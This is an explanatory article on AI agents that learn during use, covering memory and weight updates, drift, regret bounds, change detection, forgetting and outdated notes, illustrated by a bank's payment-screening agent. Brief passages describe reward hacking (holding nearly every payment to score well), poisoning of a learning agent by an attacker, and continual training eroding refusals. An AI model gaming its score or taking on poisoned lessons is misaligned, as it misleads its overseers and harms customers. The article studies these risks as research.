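# Reliability of AI agents that learn while in use, in changing or hostile environments

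## What does it mean for an AI agent to learn while it is in use?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by observing, deciding and acting, often through software tools. A coding agent, for example, reads a repository, edits files and runs tests until it has fixed a bug. Most agents today run on a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers set during training) and its context (the text it is currently given). Developers usually fix the weights before release and start every session with a blank context. A frozen agent is one that carries nothing over from one session to the next.

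Continual learning is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its experience during use. Researchers found in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first, according to the history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work for agents. From 2023, developers built agents that instead keep lessons and reusable procedures between tasks without changing the weights. An agent's learned state is everything in it that experience can change: context, stored memory, tools, instructions and weights. A checkpoint is a saved version of the learned state that people can test, release or restore.

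### The update rule

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a learning system by an internal state that changes from turn to turn. In slightly simplified notation:

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

Here zₜ is the learned state at step t, xₜ is the input, aₜ is the agent's action and rₜ is the feedback that follows. U, the update mechanism, is whatever procedure turns these four into the next state. The agent draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on both zₜ and xₜ, so its answer to the same request may change between March and June as z changes. In a frozen agent, z stays at its starting value z₀. Such an agent can still answer the same question differently on two tries because it samples its actions, but the probability of each answer stays the same.

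*Continual Learning Exam* divides an agent's state into its weights and everything kept outside them, and treats an agent with fixed weights as the case where only the outside part changes. The learning rule U can also change. For example, an agent that keeps notes can write a note about how to take notes, and from then on it learns by a different rule.

A bank might use an AI agent to screen payments. The agent runs on a language model with fixed weights. For each payment, it looks up the customer's record and either approves the payment or holds it for staff to check. It keeps written notes on past cases and a figure for each customer's normal payment amount, which it revises based on outcomes. When the agent holds a payment, it gets feedback the same day, because staff call the customer and record a verdict. An approved payment counts as genuine unless the customer disputes it, perhaps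 weeks later.

Suppose the normal payment m for one customer is €100 and the agent holds any payment above 3m. After each genuine payment x, m moves a tenth of the way towards x, to m + 0.1(x − m). The customer's business grows and she starts paying a supplier €400 at a time. The agent holds the first payment because the limit is €300. Staff clear it, m rises to €130 and the limit to €390, so the agent holds the second payment too. Once staff clear that one, m is €157 and the limit is €471, so the third payment goes through. A frozen agent that kept m at €100 would hold every €400 payment.

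### Context, storage and weights

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the change is stored. At the level of context, information builds up over the turns of one session and disappears when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, learns this way when it runs as one long conversation. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) ran it this way through whole sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about one unfamiliar database, while the software condensed the conversation as it grew. Whether such an agent is frozen depends on what counts as one use. It carries nothing over if the bank wipes the context after every payment, but it learns for a week if the bank leaves the session open that long.

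At the level of storage, the agent writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. The memory and skills features of Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex work this way. A skill is a written procedure that the agent can follow again. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a research method of the same type, in which a coding agent revises its written skills from feedback while the model stays frozen. The agent also has to work out which tasks should use which skill. Otherwise, a repair rule learned from one class of bug can end up in the instructions for another. The payment agent's notes and its figure for m are both examples of learning at this level.

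At the third level, the agent's weights change. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on set of weights after every round of attempts and kept it throughout a stream of tasks. The closest example among products is Composer, a coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, retrain it on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Composer is a borderline case because Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions that a provider releases.

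| | Context | Storage | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a change lasts | Until the session ends | Until someone deletes or overwrites the entry | Until further training or a restored checkpoint |
| Can people read it? | Yes, as text | Yes, if the store holds text | Hardly |
| How to undo it | End the session | Edit or delete the entry | Go back to a checkpoint and lose everything learned since |
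| Who shares it | Usually one user | One user or many | One user or everyone on that model |

These are tendencies, and actual systems mix the levels. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats legibility and sharing as matters of degree and adds another, whether updates are bounded, meaning whether there is a limit on how far they can move the agent from the checkpoint that people tested. Opaque, unbounded updates are the worst combination, because nobody can read what has changed or easily remove it. That is a good argument for text memories, which people can edit freely, but it probably won't decide the choice between text and weights. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* points out that text is more efficient for storing some memories and weights for others.

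Undoing a change is also harder than it appears from the table. If the payment agent has relied on a false note for a month, it has written other notes about the payments it approved because of that note, and these remain after the false note is deleted. The problem is worse when agents share notes or instructions. Several Claude Code subagents (helper agents working on parts of one job) can already work from a single instructions file. At the bank, a wrong note in a shared store affects everybody's payments, while a wrong value of m hurts only one customer.

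### Reliability, stability and resilience

Reliability means doing the task acceptably and consistently under stated conditions for a stated time. This is close to the ISO 8402 definition, which Xing and Lin (2025) borrow from engineering in *Looking Forward*. They add that an agent's "required function" includes planning and safe adaptation, which makes it much harder to specify than a pump's. An agent is stable if small disturbances and ordinary updates lead to small, bounded changes in its behaviour. Resilience is the ability to withstand, detect and recover from faults or attacks.

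An agent can be reliable, stable or resilient without having the other two properties. The payment agent might decide 99 payments in 100 correctly all year, provided that staff verdicts are correct. But if one wrong verdict would make it hold every payment to Portugal, and the bank has kept no checkpoint, it is neither stable nor resilient, even though it is reliable under the stated condition. A frozen agent with a five-year-old picture of normal spending is very stable, since no single payment or verdict changes it, but it wrongly holds one payment in five and has no way of detecting the problem. A third agent changes sharply after routine updates and misses its fraud target most weeks, but alarms catch each change within the hour and staff restore the last good checkpoint. This agent is resilient, but neither stable nor reliable.

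Xing and Lin write that agents need to learn and adapt in real time to stay resilient in changing or adversarial environments. This assumes that the learning works. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) are more cautious in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. They write that adaptability should in theory improve reliability, but that the usual methods are still poor enough to cause failures themselves. They also assume that security measures already keep attackers out, so the case for caution is stronger when attackers can get in.

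An invariant is a requirement that must hold at every step, whatever the agent has learned. For example, "No payment above €10,000 goes out without a person's approval" is an invariant if something other than the agent's own notes enforces it.

### A world that drifts, a world that reacts, and an opponent

Drift is change over time in the environment or in the right response to it. In the simplest setting, the agent's actions don't affect the drift. For example, prices rise and people spend more before Christmas, and the agent would see the same payments whatever it did. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where only the inputs change, from semantic shift, where the right answers change too. Larger payments in December are a covariate shift. A new law that forbids a previously ordinary kind of transfer causes a semantic shift, and it invalidates what the agent has learned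 about such transfers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead distinguishes slow trends from sudden changes of fact. In a slow trend, the learner should keep whatever persists from year to year. After a sudden change, it should rewrite one belief and leave the rest alone, so a method tuned for slow trends may handle sudden changes badly.

In this setting, regret is a simple measure of how well a learner has done. It is the learner's total loss minus that of a chosen comparison strategy on the same sequence of events. Over 20 genuine payments of €400, the learning agent makes two needless holds and the frozen agent makes 20. If each needless hold costs the bank €5, the agents lose €10 and €100. A strategy that had the right limit from the start would lose nothing, so their regrets relative to it are also €10 and €100.

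The comparison becomes doubtful once the world reacts to the agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways this happens: users and other parts of the environment respond to what the system did, or the system picks its own next input, for instance by choosing which tool to call. A customer tired of held payments may split them into smaller ones or leave for another bank. The bank can then no longer judge a different agent by running it on last month's payments, because that agent would have received different payments. The bank also needs to watch for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent scored only on disputed payments can score very well by holding nearly every payment.

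In the third setting, somebody wants the agent to fail. An adaptive adversary chooses each move after seeing what the agent has done. The matching measure is policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted had the learner acted differently. Poisoning means supplying false or slanted experience so that the agent learns what the attacker wants. A thief who has the customer's phone as well as her account can send two payments of €400, confirm both when the bank rings, and see the third go through. The agent's inputs, actions and feedback are the same as with the growing business, so the update rule produces the same learned state. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker who requests a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that gradually shift what a system will refuse. They also stress that ordinary use can cause the same shift without an attacker, which makes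 it hard to infer the cause from the behaviour.

### Why not simply freeze the agent?

Freezing a model has advantages. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that evaluators of a frozen model test a fixed object, so the result holds until the next update, when they test again. With a learning agent, they would have to examine whole trajectories of behaviour. A frozen agent can still keep up to date, because its developers can release new versions and it can look up current facts through its tools. If an attacker fools it in one session, it still starts the next session unchanged.

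The best direct evidence for learning comes from Mirtaheri and colleagues, who tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored every task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. The frozen agent, which did not learn, succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying earlier attempts in the agent's context raised success to 49.4% under the best policy for choosing them. Reinforcement learning on the weights, which makes the better-scoring attempts more likely, reached 37.0% on its own and 51.6% with retained context. Another weight method, which trains the model to match its own answers given with hindsight, reached 27.1%, slightly below the frozen agent. The tasks in each environment had a lot in common, which favours learning. Retained experience also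 had a drawback on the database tasks, where agents increasingly submitted answers without querying the database first.

Asawa and colleagues found smaller benefits with much larger models. They ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and expressed the difference as a share of the improvement still possible. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, achieved 25.4% of that improvement. Dedicated memory systems generally did worse than plain history, and accumulated state often hurt performance, partly because systems kept beliefs that were no longer true. *Continual Learning Exam* covers newer models, and its best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. That figure is hard to interpret as a measure of learning because there is no frozen run to compare it with and failing a level locks the ones after it. *Memory-Centric Continual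 Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

Industry still has reasons to want models that learn while in use. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models at Bosch that predict when machines need maintenance, across 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The older configurations stayed in operation, and there was too much sensor data to keep in full and retrain on each time. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. These were prediction models, not agents, and the alternatives included other ways of updating, so the result supports learning without forgetting more than it supports updating a model over leaving it fixed.

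Whether learning is worthwhile for the bank depends on what mistakes cost. Over those 20 payments, the learning agent saves €90 in needless holds. But by the end its limit for this customer is about €1,090, so it would approve an €800 theft that the frozen agent would have stopped. On these figures, learning saves the bank money on average only if the chance of such a theft is below 90/800, or about 11%. The chance is surely lower than that for an ordinary customer, but it may be higher when a thief can choose the account and the moment. A cheaper alternative is for staff to reset the limit by hand after the first needless hold, which would do slightly better than the learning agent. That is practical for a few hundred business customers, but hardly for several million.

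## How fast can the environment change before a learning agent falls behind?

A learning agent estimates the present from the past, so it is always somewhat out of date when the environment changes. How far it falls behind depends on how fast the environment changes, how noisy the agent's experience is and how much of the past it uses. In the simplest models, the typical error grows with the cube root of the speed of change, so an environment that changes eight times faster roughly doubles the error. There is no critical speed at which learning stops working. If the change never slows, some error remains however long the agent learns.

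### Kinds of drift

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, classify drift by how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, a new pattern replaces the old one at once. In gradual drift, both exist side by side for a while as the new one becomes more common. In incremental drift, a single pattern changes continuously. Drift can also recur, as when an old pattern comes back every year. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives examples from fraud. A policy change that sets off new kinds of fraud overnight is sudden drift, and the surge around Black Friday is recurring drift.

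The right response depends on the type of change. Suppose a customer of the bank moves from a supplier she pays €100 to one she pays €400. If she switches in a day, the payment agent should forget the €100 payments. If she uses both suppliers for two months, the average of €250 matches none of her payments, and the agent would do better to remember two normal amounts. If she has one supplier who raises prices a little each month, an average of recent payments works well. But if she pays €400 only in December, an agent that relies on recent payments will adapt to that amount just as her payments fall back to €100 in January.

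Covariate shift (a change in the inputs) shows up in the payments themselves, but semantic shift (a change in the right answers) typically shows up only in the verdicts, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out. If thieves switch to a kind of payment that the agent approves, weeks can pass before customers dispute the payments and the agent has anything to learn from.

### How much of the past should the agent use?

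Suppose the agent estimates a customer's normal payment by averaging her last W payments. Individual payments scatter around the true normal amount with standard deviation σ, and the true amount rises by v with each payment. The estimate is then wrong for two reasons. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves a variance of σ²/W. The payments in the average are also about W/2 payments old on average, so the estimate lags behind by about vW/2. Together, the expected squared error is roughly:

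E(W) = σ²/W + v²W²/4

A longer memory W reduces the noise term but increases the lag term. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, −σ²/W² + v²W/2, equals zero, which gives W = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3).

With €100 as the unit of money, σ = 1 and v = 0.01 mean that payments scatter by €100 and the normal amount rises by €1 per payment. The best W is then about 27, and the squared error is about 0.055, a typical miss of €24. If the normal amount rises eight times faster, by €8 per payment, the best W falls to about 7, the squared error quadruples to about 0.22, and the typical miss rises to €47.

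| Payments averaged | Typical miss, drift of €1 per payment | Typical miss, drift of €8 per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | €38 | €47 |
| 19 | €25 | €79 |
| 27 | €24 | €110 |
| 100 | €51 | €400 |

The agent's actual rule, which moves m a tenth of the way towards each genuine payment, has the same noise and lag as an average over 19 payments. That is close to ideal for the slow drift but poor for the fast one. Judging by the table, if nobody knows how fast the drift is, the bank should choose the shorter memory, because using 27 payments when 7 would be best adds €63 to the typical miss, while using 7 when 27 would be best adds €14.

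### Why no tuning removes the error

A better formula helps if the drift is predictable. If the normal amount rose by €1 with each payment, the agent could fit a straight line through the payments and eliminate the lag. But real drift can stop or reverse, and then the data limit how closely any formula can track it.

Suppose the normal amount has been steady and then starts to rise or fall by €1 per payment. After 20 payments, the two possible amounts are €40 apart. With normally distributed scatter of €100, even the best statistical test on those 20 payments gets the direction wrong about 30% of the time. Any estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least €20. This limit applies to every method, from a simple average to a neural network. Waiting for more payments doesn't solve the problem, because the amount may have changed direction again by then. *Nonparametric Density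 Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) proves more generally that if data fall into k categories and their distribution can change by up to Δ per step, every estimator has a worst-case error of order at least (kΔ)^(1/3).

Researchers have studied the same problem since 1991 for agents that learn a yes-or-no rule, such as "hold" or "approve". The bounds depend on Δ and on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. According to *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015), a learner that is always told the correct answer can keep its error rate to order √(dΔ), so it can keep the rate at ε if Δ is at most of order ε²/d. If the answers it is told can be wrong in arbitrary ways, its error rate exceeds that of the best available rule by order (dΔ)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, if dΔ is one in a million, the error rate is 0.1% in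 the first case and the excess error is 1% in the second.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that honest, random mistakes by staff are less harmful than arbitrary ones in principle, but probably not in practice. They studied rules that separate cases with a straight boundary, where each verdict has a limited chance of being flipped. A learner with unlimited computing time can achieve the square-root rate. Their fast algorithm achieves only the cube-root rate, and they give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can do better.

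*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents a way to choose the memory length without knowing the drift rate, which a bank rarely knows. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the newest observation. At each window size r, it compares the estimate from the last r observations with the estimate from the last 2r. If the two differ by no more than noise would explain, it doubles the window and repeats the comparison. If they clearly differ by more, something has changed in the older half, so it stops and uses the last r observations. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the error from the best window. The proof requires independent observations, and a customer's payments often aren't independent.

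### Regret against a moving target

Regret puts the cost of lagging in terms of decisions. Let fₜ(x) be the loss from action x at step t, and let xₜ be the action that the agent takes. Regret against the best fixed action is:

R = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best action at every step:

D = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ minₓ fₜ(x)

Dynamic regret can be much larger than regret against the best fixed action. Suppose a customer pays €100 each time for half the year and €400 each time for the other half, and the loss is the squared error. The best fixed estimate is €250, so an agent that always used it would have zero regret against the best fixed action, even though it missed every payment by €150. Its dynamic regret would grow with every payment. A guarantee of low regret against a fixed action is therefore of little use in a drifting environment.

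*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives a lower bound on dynamic regret in terms of a variation budget V, which limits how much the losses can change in total over T steps. This total is the sum of the largest changes in loss for any action between one step and the next. For convex losses, where the agent gets a noisy reading of the slope at its chosen action, the paper proves that no method can guarantee dynamic regret below a constant times V^(1/3)T^(2/3), which averages to order (V/T)^(1/3) per step.

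A simple method achieves this rate by running an ordinary learning algorithm and restarting it from scratch every B steps. Relearning after each restart adds regret of order √B, for a total of about T/√B. Changes in the environment between restarts add at most 2BV. These two amounts balance when B is of order (T/V)^(2/3). Over a million steps, the method should restart about every 10,000 steps if V = 1, giving average regret of order 0.01, and about every 100 steps if V = 1,000, giving average regret of order 0.1.

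If the environment keeps changing at the same pace, V grows in proportion to T and the average regret stops falling. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. In the payment example, this happens because, with steady drift, the agent gains nothing from payments older than its best window, so ten years of records are no more useful than one year of records.

The budget is a crude measure of difficulty. A December peak uses up some of it every year, even if the agent can predict the peak. Large, rare changes are often easier to handle than the budget implies, because the agent can learn during the quiet periods between them. For L sudden changes over T steps, the best possible regret is of order √(LT), or √(L/T) per step. One change every 10,000 steps therefore adds about 0.01 to regret per step, omitting constants. As with the budget, average regret never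 falls if changes keep coming at the same rate.

### When the agent sees only the results of its own actions

Suppose the agent can confirm a held payment by phone, text message or app. Text messages worked badly in March, so it stopped using them. If the bank fixes the problem in June, the agent won't find out unless it tries them again. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that this difficulty remains even if every try gives an exact answer. The agent also does worse if it doesn't know how much change to expect. With A options, T steps and no noise, a single policy that must handle any amount of change does worse by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4) than policies that know the amount in advance. For three options and 30,000 payments, that is a factor of ten, omitting constants. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm loses almost nothing from not knowing the amount of change,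 because it observes every outcome.

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situation comes next. The standard model has S situations, A actions and H steps per episode, with a table of probabilities and rewards for every combination. Suppose an agent has worked out the best plan, and then the outcome probabilities for one action in one situation change slightly. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that updating even an approximate value of the best plan can take time almost proportional to SAH, the size of the whole table. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

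The agent has to do this computation even if someone tells it exactly what has changed, because a change in one situation can alter the value of everything that leads to it. Adding a new action takes much less computation, so a new way of contacting customers should be easier to absorb than a change in how an existing one works. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may be better than updating, but their result is for the worst case, and many real problems have structure that makes updating easier.

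Restarting only when needed requires a reliable test for change. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), Wei and Luo proposed MASTER, a method that restarts when its tests detect a change. They stated that it achieves the best possible regret without requiring prior knowledge of how much the environment changes. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli showed in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) that these tests cannot trigger a restart in runs shorter than about 1.24 billion steps. In *DARLING* (2026), the same three researchers reported an error in MASTER's proof that they believe nobody can repair.

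Their replacement, also called DARLING, acts at random in occasional episodes only to check whether rewards or outcomes have changed, and restarts the learner if they have. They prove that with N sudden changes in T episodes, regret of order √(SAH³NT) is unavoidable. For 100 situations (S), 2 actions (A), 5 steps per episode (H) and 10 changes in a million episodes, this comes to half a point per episode out of a possible 5, ignoring constant factors. DARLING matches the bound up to logarithmic factors if the changes are far enough apart and its random episodes reach the situations that change. A bank could hardly use it as it stands, because acting at random would mean deliberately approving some suspicious payments.

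A model with fixed weights might also learn to adapt well. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can match the best possible dynamic regret if it trains on enough examples of a good learning algorithm at work. But the training set must grow as T³ log T, where T is the number of steps, so it runs into the billions for 1,000 steps.

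### Detecting a change, and what it costs

The classic method for detecting a sudden change is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score g:

gₙ = max(0, gₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

Here ℓ(x) is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of observation x after the change and its probability before. Suppose the bank wants to detect when a customer's average payment has jumped from €100 to €200, with a standard deviation of €100. Then ℓ(x) = (x − 150)/100, so a payment of €250 adds 1 to the score and a payment of €100 subtracts 0.5. The score stays near zero before the change. Afterwards it climbs by an average of 0.5 per payment, and the method raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

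Lowering the detection threshold catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with one simulated run, in which the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

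No method can avoid this trade-off. If false alarms may occur only once every γ observations on average, and γ is large, the detection delay is at least about ln γ / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that each observation after the change provides for it. At one false alarm per 1,000 payments, the bank needs about 6.9/0.5, or 14 payments, to detect the jump to €200. A jump to €150 would take about 55 payments, since halving the shift quadruples the delay.

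Making false alarms rarer adds much less delay. If a million customers each make one payment a day, one false alarm per 1,000 payments means 1,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a day only doubles the delay, to about 28 payments. Fewer false alarms also preserve what the agent has learned, because each one makes it restart and estimate the normal amount again from a handful of payments.

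These delays count from when the evidence arrives. If the evidence consists of disputes that take six weeks, the bank has to add six weeks. Some detectors avoid the wait by monitoring the inputs or the agent's own decisions, but they can miss a change in the right answer if the inputs and decisions stay the same. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, inserted changes at known points, and compared 14 detectors on them. Three detectors, called SEED, STEPD and ABCD, did consistently better than the rest. The shuffling also removed seasonal patterns, so the results don't show how often a detector would mistake a seasonal change, such as one in December, for a lasting one.

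Language-model agents usually have no such detector and have to notice changes by reasoning about what they see. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks where a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One relevant factor replaces another, and a different factor reverses its effect. The agents could test cases of their choice at any time. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67. It also did best at identifying what had changed, with 64%, compared with 48% for GPT-6 Sol and 10% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

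Removing the change raised scores by 6.2 points on average, while keeping the results of past cases visible raised them by 9.4. The change therefore lowered scores less than the agents' failure to gather enough useful evidence did. More testing was not enough on its own. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most tests, an average of 113 per task, and rechecked the most old cases after the change, but scored only 53. Agents that keep written notes can also go on using a note long after a change has made it false.

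## Why can experience make an agent worse at its work?

An agent can get worse through learning even if its environment stays the same. If learning changes its weights, training on new work can overwrite what the agent needs for old work, and very long training can leave it less able to learn. If learning adds to a stored memory, the old entries remain, but some are out of date, some were wrong from the start, and some apply to a different kind of task. The agent may also fail to find the entry it needs.

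### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so updating them for one task also changes how the network does the others. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old ability through training on something new.

An example with a single weight θ shows how it happens. Let the loss be θ² on the old task and (θ − 1)² on the new one. Training on the old task brings θ to 0. The agent then trains on the new task alone, and each step moves θ a little way down the slope of the new loss:

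θ ← θ − 0.1 × 2(θ − 1)

Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and eventually to 1. The new loss falls from 1 to 0, and the old loss rises from 0 to 1. The first step does little harm, since it cuts the new loss by 0.36 and adds only 0.04 to the old one. From the fourth step on, the old loss rises by more than the new loss falls, but a developer who tracks only the new loss sees an improvement at every step.

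A simple remedy is to add a penalty λθ² to the new loss, which pulls θ back towards its old value of 0. Training then ends at θ = 1/(1 + λ).

| Penalty strength λ | Final θ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off. Plasticity is the capacity to learn new abilities, and stability here means keeping old ones, a narrower sense than the one defined earlier. With one weight, no λ makes both losses small, because the two tasks need different values of θ.

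Real networks have billions of weights, so a solution that suits both tasks often exists, but training fails to find it. Suppose a network has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, the old loss is θ₁² and the new loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)². Both losses are zero at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. But training on the new task from (0, 0) moves both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the old loss is 0.25.

### Methods against forgetting

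Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), holds back the weights that matter most to the old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the network's output on the old task depends on it. In the example with two weights, F is 2 for θ₁ and 0 for θ₂, so the penalty holds θ₁ in place and leaves θ₂ free. Training then ends at (0, 1) with both losses at zero. With λ = 1, a penalty that treated the weights alike would leave both losses at about 0.11. The method is only approximate in a real network, because it ignores how weights interact and the estimate holds only near the old values. After many tasks, the penalties may also leave few weights free to change.

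Replay mixes examples from old tasks into the new training data. In the example with two weights, any fixed share of old examples, however small, eventually leads to the perfect solution. When the tasks really conflict, as in the example with one weight, a 10% share of old examples lowers the loss on the old task only from 1 to 0.81. Replay also requires keeping the old data, which was impractical for Bosch's sensor records and may be unlawful for some bank records.

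Developers can also limit what an update changes. A low-rank update adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-8 update has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far. A sparse update changes only a few selected weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues compared the two in *Continual learning via sparse memory finetuning* (2025), using a model with a large table of memory slots. Their sparse update changed only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. After the model learned the new facts, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 89% with full training, 71% with low-rank updates and 11% with sparse updates.

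How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else supplies, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on the scores of its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning forget less for the same performance on the new task. They attribute this to a smaller change in the model's behaviour.

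Suppose the bank trained the weights of its payment agent so that every message about a held payment included a phone number. At present, 60% of messages have no number, 30% have it at the end and 10% have it at the start. If the agent learned only from its own messages that included a number, it would put the number at the end 75% of the time and at the start 25% of the time. If it learned from staff examples that all had the number at the start, it would always put it there. Both agents would do what the bank asked, but the second would depart further from the original behaviour, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.3 compared with 0.9 for the first.

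Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. In a small experiment with images, they trained a network on supervised examples constructed to keep the divergence as low as possible, and it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from staying close to the original behaviour, which supervised training can also do with well-chosen examples.

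This result may not extend to months of updates. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) cites later research in which on-policy reinforcement learning led to severe forgetting over a sequence of tasks. An agent that keeps training on its users' work also learns from a sequence of tasks. It may forget refusals and other safe habits too, since it learned those in earlier training.

### Loss of plasticity

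A network can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of image apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The researchers tested each network on the task it had just trained on, so forgetting does not explain the drop.

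One cause is dead units. A common type of unit outputs max(0, wx), where x is its input and w its weight. If x is always positive and an update pushes w down to −0.1, the output is 0 for every input. A small change in w leaves the output at 0, so the slope is zero and training can never reactivate the unit. Over thousands of tasks, more and more units can die this way. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values.

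Later research found several other causes. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle and colleagues, 2024) showed that fixing any one of them is not enough. Combining layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, worked well on the paper's artificial tasks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reported a related problem in language models. A model with a billion weights did more than 2% worse after instruction training if its developers had first trained it on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) instead of 2.3 trillion.

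It is unclear how soon an agent in use would reach this point. Dohare's networks were small and started from random weights, while a language-model agent starts from a large trained network and usually gets small updates. The payment agent does not have this problem because its weights are fixed.

### Facts that have gone out of date

Agents with fixed weights still face the stability–plasticity trade-off. Asawa and colleagues tested agents that learn through context and notes by changing the environment partway through a series of problems. They measured stability by how much experience helped on the first problem after a change, and plasticity by how much it helped on later problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best on stability but adapted less well to new information. Agents with their full history in context adapted fastest, but those using GPT-5.4 lost almost all the benefit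 of experience after a change.

Notes usually fail in the opposite way to weights, by keeping what the agent should drop. In an example from *MoM* (2026), a runner tells an assistant that their personal best over five kilometres is 27:12, and later mentions in passing beating a best of 25:50. When the runner asks for their current best, a memory search typically returns 27:12, because the older sentence is more similar to the question. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) argues that no similarity threshold can solve this, since a sentence that contradicts a stored fact may resemble it as closely as one that repeats it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined agents' traces and found that when the search returns both values, agents may average them, ask the user or choose the old one.

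Outdated memory can be worse than none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, ran 50 simulations of 160 tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool and a hidden rule determined which one worked. While the rule was fully reversed, an agent that kept every past success in memory completed 21.0% of tasks. An agent with no memory completed 30.9%, and one that retired contradicted entries completed 95.0%. The results were almost the same when the tools operated on real files.

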